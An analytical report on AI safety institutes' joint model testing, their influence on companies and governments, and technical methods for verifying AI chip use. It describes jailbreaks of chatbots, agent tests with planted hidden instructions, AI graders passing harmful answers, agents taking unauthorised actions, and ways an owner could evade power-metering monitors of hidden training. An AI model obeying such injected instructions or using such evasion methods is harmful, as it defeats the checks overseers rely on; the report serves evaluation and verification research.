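Canada's institute says it will build on the country's strong AI research community, and its partnership with CIFAR is a practical way to do that. Britain hoped that its systemic safety grants would help it take a leading role in AI. Japan and Singapore may choose research that suits their national strengths, but this is only an inference from the work they do.

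Ministers present safety research as a way to increase the use of AI. DSIT said the Challenge Fund would build public trust and so encourage adoption and economic growth. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* made a similar argument for the Alignment Project in 2026. In October, HM Treasury wrote that Britain would get the economic benefits of AI only if its businesses and public services could withstand AI-enabled threats.

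The criteria that UK AISI listed for choosing alignment projects were relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability. They did not include growth, so ministers' aims probably affect which programmes exist more than which applicants win. UK AISI acknowledges that it has changed its research in response to government priorities. The clearest example is that it stopped researching bias in 2025.

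## What do the institutes do together?

Each institute chooses research to suit its own government, but most of their published joint work is about making test results comparable. If British and Japanese testers report different scores for one model, ministers can't tell whether the model behaved differently or the testers worked differently.

Countries can produce comparable results without adopting the same rules. As CSIS explained, governments that measure a property in the same way can still require different amounts of it, as they do with the safety of cars and aircraft. With comparable results, developers would also avoid having to prove a model's safety in ten different ways to ten governments.

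### The International Network

The institutes launched their network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, six months after governments agreed in Seoul to form it. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) lists ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul statement and were potential members, but the US government confirmed in September that Kenya would take the last place. The launch came with more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, according to Jackson (2024), *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*.

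In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* said the new name reflected the group's "evolving priorities" and its aim of keeping evaluation science up to date with the technology.

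MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) drew attention to the missing word. The official reason for the new name explains why "measurement" and "evaluation" were added, but not why "safety" was removed. Britain and the United States had both dropped the word from their own institutes' names earlier that year, which probably influenced the change. Still, the new name fairly describes what the members had been doing. The network still had the same ten members when it met in Seoul in July 2026.

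### Three rounds of joint testing

| Round | Who took part | Models | Tasks | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, multilingual questions | Mostly English; one test in 14 languages |
| Published February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, UK, Australia, Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Harmful requests and jailbreaks | 10 |
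| Published July 2025 | The same nine members | Two unnamed models for fraud and leaks, two for hacking | Fraud, leaks of sensitive information, hacking | 9 for fraud and leaks |

The first round was a trial run on easy public tests. The three institutes' scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, at first differed by more than five percentage points, even though the American and Singaporean teams had shown the model the same eight worked examples (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

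The teams compared their code and read the model's answers together. They found that they had set different limits on the length of its reasoning and used different programs to extract its final answer. A model can lose marks for a correct solution if the software cuts it off too early or takes the answer from the wrong place. After the teams resolved these differences, the model's score in Singapore's test rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the 96.4% in the American test and 94.8% in the British one.

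The American, Singaporean and British institutes got different scores for the same model on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. The American team got 82.7, Singapore 77.5 and Britain 73.3. The Americans had told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining their instructions, while the other two teams had used basic ones. The gap came from these different methods and not from a mistake that could be fixed, so the institutes looked at how results varied across prompting methods instead of choosing one score.

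#### Ten languages

In the second round, the institutes tested whether safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the round, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts into nine languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Singapore tested the models in English and all nine other languages, and Australia and Japan ran their own tests in Mandarin Chinese and Japanese. Each institute had people check the answers in the languages they knew.

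*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reported that safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, and that protection against jailbreaks was weakest. On privacy, though, the models did worse in English than in other languages. Humans judged 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The main results came from a single run in each language, so small differences between languages don't mean much.

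The more useful result was that a third AI model, which graded every response, disagreed with the human graders in 18.9% of cases in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. It often wrongly accepted answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. For example, one tested model was asked whether a lock of hair from a named person would work for a DNA test. It mentioned legal and ethical concerns but also explained what the test would need. The AI grader accepted this answer, but the human grader rejected it.

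Translation caused problems that graders could not fix. Canadian staff found that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* tested nothing in Canada, where the poem's copyright expired in 2016. Vij and colleagues recommended adapting prompts to each culture instead of translating them literally.

#### Agents

In the third round the institutes tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks, and Britain led the work on hacking. For fraud and leaks, the institutes prepared 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The tools were simulated, so no agent could send a real email or move real money. In some tasks the user made a harmful request. In others the request was innocent, but a file or web page contained hidden instructions to steal data.

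*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the other about 23%. These pass rates reflect competence as well as safety, because an agent could fail an innocent task either by refusing to help or by being unable to use its tools. The agents failed to carry out about 30% of the innocent tasks in English.

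In tests where the user was innocent, both models passed more often in Farsi than in English, even when someone else had planted malicious instructions. The Canadian institute, which checked the Farsi results, thought this was simply because the models were worse at following the planted instructions in Farsi. It expected them to become less safe in that language as they became more capable.

AI graders also had more trouble grading agents than chatbots. One grader disagreed with humans in 15–36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23–41%. When an agent started a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, humans counted it as a failure, but some AI graders passed it.

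For the hacking tests, UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two openly released models on 119 tasks from two public collections. They agreed on a starting setup, with ten attempts at each task, and then changed one setting at a time. Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped analyse the results. The United States isn't listed as a participant in this round or the one before it, but the institutes used US CAISI's version of one of the collections.

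Most of the changes made little difference. Rewording the instructions or removing a tool had no significant effect, and doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. One model performed worse as the testers increased the randomness of its output, but the report's summary names the wrong model.

The token result soon became a poor guide to newer models. The two models had stopped improving before 1 million tokens, but in UK AISI's April 2026 test, Claude Mythos Preview was still improving near 100 million. Seah and colleagues warned that stronger models might need more tokens, and advised testers to first find the point of diminishing returns for a comparable model.

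Faults in the tests may have mattered more than any of these settings. A search for error messages found possible technical problems in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. The instructions for one task were to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was really called "encrypt.py", and this caused four failures in ten attempts. A country that ran the task without reading the transcripts would have counted those failures as evidence that the model was bad at hacking.

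### The guidance promised for July 2026

In February 2026 the members published eight points they agreed on, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists. They agreed, for example, that testers should decide what to measure before they start, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and state how uncertain their results are. Britain promised more detailed guidance in July, and the network finished it on time for its meeting in Seoul.

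*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which the network published under its new initials, NAAIMES, is for independent testers who work for businesses and governments. It builds on a draft guide that US CAISI released for comment through NIST, so American work has shaped the network's methods even though the United States did not take part in the later joint tests.

Much of its advice would have prevented the problems in the joint tests. Testers should keep full records of a model's answers, note every setting, check AI graders against human ones and try a few questions before running the whole test. They should grade all models the same way, but they may prompt each model differently to find out the most it can do.

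The guidance also tells testers not to tune their prompts on the questions they use for the final score, because a high score could then come from tailoring the prompt to those particular questions. It suggests setting aside 2–5 questions for early experiments, then using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final score.

On a small test, however, this split leaves few questions for the final score. One of the hacking collections in the third round has 40 tasks, so the final score would come from about 8–12 of them. If a model solved five out of ten, its true success rate could plausibly be from 24% to 76%. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says that the number of questions in each group usually matters more.

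The bigger weakness is that the guidance covers only existing tests that a computer can mark. The Australian government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) confirms that it excludes red-teaming, agents, uplift studies, building new tests and interpreting results. These include most of the methods UK AISI relies on to judge whether a model is dangerous. A company could follow the guidance in full and still learn very little about whether its model could take over a computer network.

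Starting with automated tests, the easy part, was reasonable because ten governments could agree on them and new testers will probably run them first. The members plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### Britain, America and the "middle powers"

The institutes cooperate most closely in pairs. In April 2024 the United States and Britain signed a memorandum of understanding on close collaboration between their institutes. The United States also opened a dialogue with the EU AI Office on developing evaluation tools, and Britain formed partnerships with Canada and France.

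The British and American institutes have together tested what particular models can do, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 to Kimi K3 in 2026, while the network's joint tests mostly examined testing methods. The two institutes have also written a joint paper on how to analyse the records of an evaluation, which the network's guidance recommends. Their partnership has continued through a change of government in both countries and the renaming of both institutes.

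In April 2026 Britain said it also wanted to work on AI security with other "middle powers", such as France, Germany and Canada. Germany is not in the network. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said many countries wanted to learn from UK AISI after its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

Kendall insisted that this would not weaken Britain's relationship with the United States, which Britain has good reason to protect. Reuters noted that five American companies control about 70% of the world's AI computing power. France, Germany and Canada can provide researchers, money and some political influence, but they can't provide a substitute for access to American models.

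Reuters reported no budget or list of joint projects for the plan, and Kendall's department was broken up less than three months later. The whole network, including the United States, published the promised guidance, so it isn't evidence that the middle powers have started working as a group.

### What limits the cooperation

Some test results are dangerous to share, and in February the members said they still hadn't settled what evaluators should share. The Canadian institute has since argued that evaluators should disclose an evaluation's purpose and methods but withhold dangerous test questions and details of jailbreaks. This seems sensible for publications, but it doesn't settle what ten governments with different security arrangements should tell each other in private.

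Companies' agreements with individual governments are another obstacle. Anthropic's agreement with the British government gives British testers access to its models, but doesn't automatically give testers in Kenya or Japan the same access. An institute that shared a company's confidential information without permission would risk losing its own access. Developers can agree to wider sharing, as they did for the joint British and American tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, but each additional country increases the risk of a leak.

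This may be why the network has mostly tested models that anyone can download. Every member can run these models without asking the developer, but governments usually worry more about other models.

The members also differ greatly in what they can contribute. The Centre for Future Generations warned in 2024 that unequal funding could give some institutes more influence than others. Companies can add to this inequality by choosing which institutes to work with. Some told the think tank that they had picked the British institute because it did the best work.

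Smaller institutes did useful work in the joint tests. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third round, and native speakers caught mistakes that a larger institute without any would have missed. But only three members ran the hacking tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). To learn about the most dangerous capabilities, smaller members will probably depend on what Britain, the United States and perhaps the EU choose to tell them.

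China is not a member of the network. Members can still test Chinese models that developers release openly, and Britain and the United States do so regularly. But the network gives members no way to learn what Chinese testers find before a release, or to agree with those testers on how to measure a danger. China is unlikely to join while US CAISI's official tasks include assessing the AI systems of America's adversaries, so any cooperation with Chinese testers will probably have to come through direct talks between governments.

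## Does the institutes' work change what companies and governments do?

Institutes test models so that companies and governments will act on the results. A company might fix a weakness or change a release, and a government might change its policy. There is fairly good evidence that companies fix weaknesses after UK AISI's tests, but much less evidence that any institute has changed a release or a policy.

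### Repairs

In May 2026 The Indian Express reported that UK AISI's red team had recently broken through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT chatbot, getting it to give hacking tips after about six hours. The team shares such findings with the developers. "They try to fix it, report something back to us," said Xander Davies, who leads the team.

Anthropic has also described working with UK AISI, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The statement concerns Claude Fable 5, a version of Anthropic's most capable model with extra safeguards for public use. Before the launch, UK AISI, the US government, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking those safeguards. The statement doesn't specify UK AISI's share of the work or list any weaknesses the institute found.

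Davies and Anthropic both have reasons to describe the partnership as productive. It's still credible that companies fix what the institute's red team finds, because a known weakness could embarrass them later. It's harder to know what would have happened without the institute, because the companies' own red teams might have found the same weaknesses a few weeks later.

Fixing one vulnerability also tends to leave others open. Anthropic suspects that no company can currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so the realistic aim is to make attacks slower and more expensive. A foreign intelligence service could easily spare six hours of expert work, or even several times that.

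### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access to a group of key partners instead of releasing the model publicly, because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. UK AISI published its findings six days after the announcement, so the published findings can't have caused the decision.

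The institute might have warned Anthropic privately before then, but the public evidence doesn't show whether it did. Anthropic says it has worked with American officials on pre-release testing for nearly two years. US CAISI may therefore have seen the model early too, but early access wouldn't show that its tests affected the release.

UK AISI probably had more influence on how people reacted. Security experts widely cited its findings, which gave them a source other than Anthropic for the claim that the model was unusually good at hacking.

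### The June 2026 restriction

Two months later, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. Mythos 5 uses the same underlying model as Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards, and was available only to a few trusted partners.

Cai and Haslett (2026) report in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* that on the Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House that people could get around Fable's safeguards. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic, and a person familiar with its discussions said the administration had asked it for feedback. Senior officials, including the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, then spent 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily.

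On Friday evening the Commerce Department imposed export controls that required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The government's reasons are still partly unclear. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Lutnick's letter mentioned the risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China or Russia could deploy the models. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* said the same letter gave no basis for the restrictions beyond the laws it cited. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls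 on latest AI models*, reported that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about Fable.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon's researchers prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities, and that it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic said that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same code. If this is right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. But Anthropic was testing its own product and badly wanted the restriction lifted.

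The tests before release had not found a universal jailbreak. Amazon's discovery is consistent with that result if, as Anthropic says, it was much narrower. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped to test Fable and approved its release. If so, the government withdrew its approval after three days.

US CAISI played its clearest role after the order. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests. US CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and according to Anthropic its researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later.

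US CAISI's tests probably made it easier for the government to end the restriction, but outsiders can't tell how much they mattered. Officials and Anthropic's staff were also meeting almost every day, and Anthropic was offering the government more cooperation. According to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. The description of the safeguards as extraordinarily strong comes from Anthropic, which had the most to gain from it.

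The best-documented change to a release began with a rival company's report and a decision by senior officials. An institute's tests may have helped to reverse that change. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI said such a process shouldn't become the long-term default.

The case also shows how little agreement there is about when a bypass is serious enough to justify action. UK AISI's bypass of ChatGPT went to OpenAI for repair, while Amazon's bypass of Fable reached the White House and led to a withdrawal. Anthropic has proposed scoring each jailbreak on four questions:

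- How much more can an attacker do with it than with existing tools?
- How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much work does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can someone find or obtain it?

Amazon's technique would score low on the first question if Anthropic's tests were right. Anthropic is drafting the scheme with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, so companies would help decide how seriously to take flaws in their own products. Government testers seem better placed to do the scoring, since they don't lose sales when a jailbreak gets a high score.

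### Government policy

UK AISI has had unusually direct access to ministers. In May 2026 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also AI adviser to Keir Starmer, then prime minister. The institute therefore probably influenced British policy, but private advice rarely leaves evidence that outsiders can check. Burnham's use of the institute's November letter shows that the institute can affect what a prime minister says, though the letter has not yet led to a law.

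The institute's influence is easier to see in Australia. Leung travelled there in 2025 to meet government leaders, and the government announced its own institute that November. Olivia Shen of the United States Studies Centre, a think tank at the University of Sydney, helped organise the visit and described the British institute as a template for others. However, Australia was already interested, having joined the International Network a year before the announcement, so the visit may have affected the timing and design of its institute more than the decision to have one.

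US CAISI has shaped official advice more directly. It worked with two security agencies to develop the October 2026 guidance on incidents involving AI agents, and the guidance draws on CAISI's experience of testing frontier models, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's rules or security measures. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that this differs from an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which the computer system is the target. An agent that obeys a hacker's hidden instructions doesn't count, because somebody told it what to do. Shared definitions could make companies' incident reports comparable, but companies can ignore the guidance.

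US CAISI's reports on Chinese models have had less visible effect. The administration considered putting several Chinese AI companies on a list that would have stopped Americans from using their software without a licence. Officials who feared that such measures would stifle innovation won the argument, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. The reports may have informed this debate, but they didn't lead to a ban.

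### Dependence on the companies

Critics argue that testers who need a company's permission can't be fully independent of it. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, eight leading developers agreed to let the British institute check their models before launch. A year later, *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2024) reported that the British institute had had trouble getting access to them. The American institute did not announce its first understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic until August 2024, nine months after the summit.

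Access has improved a lot since then. UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing. But companies still don't tell its researchers how they train their top models. This may make it hard to know whether a model did well because it is safer or because it was trained on similar tests.

An institute that finds a serious problem in a model can't delay the launch, so it has to persuade the company or hope that a minister acts. Publishing the problem would put more pressure on the company, but UK AISI keeps much of its research private. For example, its staff got one chatbot to give a detailed recipe for making anthrax, and the New York Times agreed to withhold the chatbot's name for safety reasons. Naming the chatbot might send attackers to it, but withholding the name also protects the developer from losing customers.

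The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) said that safety claims about AI still relied entirely on tests by companies or outsiders the companies had chosen. That is overstated, because the British and American institutes also run tests. But they need the company's consent to do so, so the criticism partly applies to them too.

In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warned against relying on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". Such faith is a particular problem for US CAISI because it no longer publishes its reports, so outsiders have to take its conclusions on trust or learn about them from the companies.

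Companies are also offering the testers more help. As the June restriction ended, Anthropic promised to assign technical staff to work with government evaluators and to provide a "significant" amount of computing power for government tests and research. This would help US CAISI do more with its small budget, but the centre would then depend on Anthropic, whose models it tests, for staff and computing power as well as for the models themselves.

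OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and support, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That could be because OpenAI finds the centre's tests useful, or because voluntary tests cost it much less than regulation would.

### Would compulsion work better?

Voluntary access may have one big advantage, because a company that trusts the testers might show them a model earlier, and let them examine it more deeply, than a law would require. If forced to cooperate, the company might provide only what the law demands and have its lawyers check every answer.

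The case of Anthropic's model Mythos Preview fits this argument. In April 2026 developers already had legal duties to the EU AI Office, but Anthropic gave the model to UK AISI, which had no legal power over it. The comparison isn't very fair, though, because the Commission couldn't enforce those duties until August, and the AI Act may not have covered a model that Anthropic had given only to selected partners. UK AISI also had a strong reputation and more specialist testers.

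The EU's powers have been in force for only four months, too short a time to show whether compulsion works. A better test will come when a developer has a dangerous new model and doesn't want to share it. If the AI Office can examine that model thoroughly and in time, the case for relying on trust, as Britain does, will look much weaker. The British approach will look better if the office only receives a lot of documents after the launch.

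The June restriction suggests that government pressure can also increase access to models. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic promised the US government expanded early access to its most important new models and their safeguards. Anthropic said its commitments combined existing work with new proposals, so the restriction didn't produce all of them. But the restriction probably strengthened the government's bargaining position. Iyer noted in 2024 that being part of government gives institutes more leverage over reluctant companies.

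Compulsion can cause problems when the rules are unclear. The Commerce Department had never used this power before, according to an export control expert, and others doubted it covered models that people use remotely. The order also cut off partners who were using Mythos 5 to defend their systems. Anthropic opposed the order but said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. A law creating such a process could give an institute's tests a clear purpose without making every test compulsory.

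### Dependence on politicians

US CAISI depends on the administration at least as much as on companies. In 2025 it narrowly escaped major cuts, and the government changed its stated purpose from safety to innovation. When Chris Fall resigned in July 2026, he was the third testing chief the administration had lost in about a year.

Fall's predecessor, Collin Burns, lost the job over his ties to Anthropic. The Pentagon had effectively blacklisted the company in February after it refused to loosen its safeguards on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Many of the people best qualified to run a testing centre have worked for a leading AI company, so a dispute between the White House and one company can rule out some of them.

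The centre regained some favour in 2026. It signed new agreements with developers in May, and Anthropic listed it among the bodies it had worked with while the government prepared the June executive order. The centre tested Fable's safeguards in the same month. The administration also wanted to nearly triple the centre's budget.

But in July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies, and did not name the centre as a participant. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* described this as a sign that the administration was sidelining it. The centre's parent, the Commerce Department, was a named participant, so the centre could still contribute through it. The administration seems to want the centre's technical skills but to be less interested in giving it stable leadership or a public voice.

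In the Fable case, Lutnick, whose department includes the centre, signed the order against Anthropic. If the centre's researchers had thought the order was a mistake, they would have had to tell Lutnick himself, and the public might never have learned that they disagreed.

After Fable returned, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an independent, industry-led body to oversee frontier AI. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises parts of the American financial sector. Such a body might be better protected from changes of president, but it would depend even more on the companies.

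UK AISI has been more stable. It has lasted through the Sunak, Starmer and Burnham governments. But it also had only an interim director in May 2026, and it had to drop its work on bias when ministers changed its remit. It still depends on ministers for its budget and its access to government.

The new US Congress could make US CAISI more open. Its incoming Democratic committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and the industry's ties to the White House, according to Lau and colleagues. Those committees could subpoena the centre's unpublished reports and ask officials why it stopped releasing them.

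## How can an outsider check what AI chips are being used for?

An institute can test only the models it knows about. If a developer promised to stop training new models for six months, tests of its existing models wouldn't reveal whether it was keeping the promise, because it could secretly train another one. To find out, someone would have to check what the developer's chips were being used for.

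Compute verification uses technical checks to let an outsider confirm an owner's claims about its AI chips without seeing the owner's secrets. It could support pacing, or deliberately limiting the speed of some frontier AI development, usually by agreement. Two rivals might both prefer to slow down but refuse to go first, because the one that kept its word would fall behind if the other cheated.

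To compare the methods, suppose a rule allows a data centre to run approved models but not to train new models or change the approved ones. The data centre is a declared facility, meaning that its owner has disclosed it and its chips to the verifier.

### What the verifier has to establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), divides the task into checks on declared and undeclared uses of chips. Under the sample rule, the verifier first has to confirm that the facility ran the models it claims to have run and that those models are approved. It then has to confirm that the facility's chips did nothing else and that the owner has no secret stock of chips elsewhere.

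These are separate problems. Even if the owner proved that an approved model answered a million questions on Monday, the verifier still wouldn't know whether the same chips were used to train a new model that night.

The owner also has to protect secrets such as its models' weights and its customers' private conversations, so the checks have to reveal only narrow facts, such as whether a workload was training. But the owner controls the chips, the software and the staff, and could use any of them to mislead the verifier.

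Baker and colleagues limited their scheme to work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. This would cover frontier training but exclude most universities and small companies.

### Metering

Metering means inferring the type of workload from limited physical measurements such as power draw. It works because training involves steps that inference doesn't. In inference, a chip runs data forward through the model to produce an answer. In training, it also runs a backward pass, which works out how each of the model's numbers contributed to an error, and then an optimiser update, which changes those numbers. The update probably consists mostly of moving data in and out of memory, so the chip's current drops in a distinctive way while it runs.

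In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200, an advanced AI chip. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip ran 17 open-weight models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

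They then tried four ways of disguising training as inference. The software caught at least 99% of attempts that split the optimiser update into pieces, slowed the training down or mixed it with decoy inference, even though each time it had learned only from examples of the other disguises. The fourth method mixed decoy inference with LoRA, a kind of training that uses fewer resources and changes only a small add-on to the model. The software caught this 48–88% of the time, depending on the model.

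An extra rule that looks for the brief dip in power during the update raised this to at least 98%. But Gargiulo and Kulp added the rule after seeing the disguise succeed, and a determined owner could look for a way around it too. The four disguises also reduced the speed of training by 28–69%.

A chip's own counters report its power use and activity, and could in principle replace the outside sensor. *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload verification* summarises a study by Rahman and Tajdari that used these counters to identify training with 98% accuracy, across nine chip models and twenty types of disguise. But the owner's software reads the counters, so it could report false numbers or replay old ones.

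#### Learning what permitted work looks like

A verifier can build software that recognises permitted work and raises an alarm at anything else, instead of software that recognises training. The verifier then doesn't have to guess how the owner will disguise training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one H200 GPU by hiding 188 bursts of training, lasting between five seconds and four minutes, in ordinary inference. The system caught all of them, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

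One alarm is too few to establish a rate. But if every chip in a facility of 10,000 produced false alarms that often, the verifier would receive about 27,000 a day. A real system would need a far lower rate or a way to follow up on each alarm with very little effort.

The owner can also tamper with the reference recordings that the software learns from. Kimpson set the alarm threshold so that 5% of the five-second windows in one set of reference recordings would exceed it. If the owner secretly trains during 5% of those recordings, the threshold rises to the level that training produces. Adding 18 windows of training to 340 windows of permitted work reduced detection of one kind of hidden training to zero.

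The system showed no sign of a problem, and a verifier who tested it with undisguised training would have seen it work almost perfectly. The verifier therefore has to know exactly what the chip is doing during the reference recording. That is easier to know for one supervised day than for a whole year.

#### One meter for the whole building

Putting a sensor on every chip would require installing and guarding a lot of equipment. A single meter on the building's power supply is simpler, but it mixes the signals from thousands of chips. The combined signal can still help a verifier, because chips that train a model together usually compute at the same time and then exchange results at the same time. They repeat this cycle about once a second, and the building's power use rises and falls with it.

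*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated such a facility. A power meter that took two readings a second could detect at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a 1% false-alarm rate. Only one of eight disguises beat the meter. Extreme variation in the amount of work per training step hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but the meter still caught at least 87% of such runs over a day. In small experiments, this disguise also increased the computing needed to train an equally good model by 93–267%.

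These results are encouraging, but they come from simulated power data, and the main simulations assume that the building's electrical equipment passes the cycle through unchanged. The method detects a regular cycle whatever its cause, so it would also flag other work with a similar cycle.

#### How much hidden work a meter can miss

An outsider can learn what kind of work a facility did more easily than how much it did. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by the same three researchers, studies how to estimate the amount. Every operation uses energy, so a facility's total energy use limits how much work it can do. But the energy per operation depends on things the owner controls, such as the chip's voltage and the format in which it stores numbers.

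Suppose a facility declares 100 operations, and an honest owner might use anything from 0.8 to 1 joule for each. The verifier has to accept a reading of up to 100 joules. A cheating owner does the declared work for 80 joules and has 20 left. If it can do hidden work for half a joule per operation, it gets 40 hidden operations. In general, the limit is

hidden operations ≤ (spare energy from declared work + spare energy from cooling and other overheads) ÷ energy per hidden operation.

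The hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free. On NVIDIA's A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues found that a power reading alone could fail to rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the facility's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work can use a faster number format. A real owner may not be able to reach this worst case, but could still hide at least 41% with a schedule designed to match the energy use of honest work.

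If the verifier could also re-run the declared work and impose other restrictions, the limit fell to 5.9%. In a facility with 100,000 chips, that is still the work of 5,900 chips. If each did 10^15 operations a second, they could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about 20 days.

Meters can also miss reinforcement learning that is split between facilities. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt many tasks and then trains it on the results. The attempts are inference, so an owner could run them in the declared facility and update the model somewhere else. The meter would correctly show that the declared facility was running only inference.

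### Network taps

A network tap is a device that copies the data passing through a cable. Chips that train a large model together must exchange a lot of data, so tapping their cables can provide evidence that a power meter can't.

The owner and the verifier would first inspect the tap together to make sure it neither leaks nor hides data, then install it on the links between chips. The tap could record all of the traffic or only a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. A hash by itself reveals almost nothing, but it prevents the owner from later passing off different data as the original traffic. Computers that both sides trust could then check whether the traffic matched the declared work.

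A tap captures only the traffic that crosses its cable, so it might miss a job that fits inside one server. An owner could also disguise training data as something else. The central step is to confirm from the traffic inside a cluster that the cluster did the claimed work and nothing more, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. They think some taps could be added to existing chips, but the strongest versions need new hardware next to the chips.

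### Attestation by secure chips

Attestation is a signed statement from secure hardware about what it is running. It depends on secure boot, which, when the chip starts, checks that its basic software is an approved version and refuses to load anything else. The approved software then identifies each program and model the chip uses, and signs a record of them with a secret key stored in the chip. The owner can't read the key, and the verifier can check the signature without knowing it.

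Under the sample rule, a chip could certify that a specific approved model had produced a given answer. If the software let nothing run without a certificate, the chip would also have to report any training. Baker and colleagues think this layer could give the clearest view of what a chip did, because the other technical layers rely on inferring it from outside.

A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets several parties run an agreed program on their combined data without showing the data to each other. UK AISI has used it to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Companies have their own reasons to improve it. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents similar tools as a way to protect the company's model weights and its users' data.

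But attestation relies on a chip that the suspect owns and can attack in private. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's products of this general kind. Security can improve, as it has on phones. Publicly known methods can now jailbreak an iPhone only if its software is several years out of date.

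A software update usually can't fix a flaw in a chip's hardware. Baker and colleagues warn that correcting one might require replacing millions of expensive chips. Even with perfect hardware, the verification software has to recognise a model or training program that the owner has disguised as something else.

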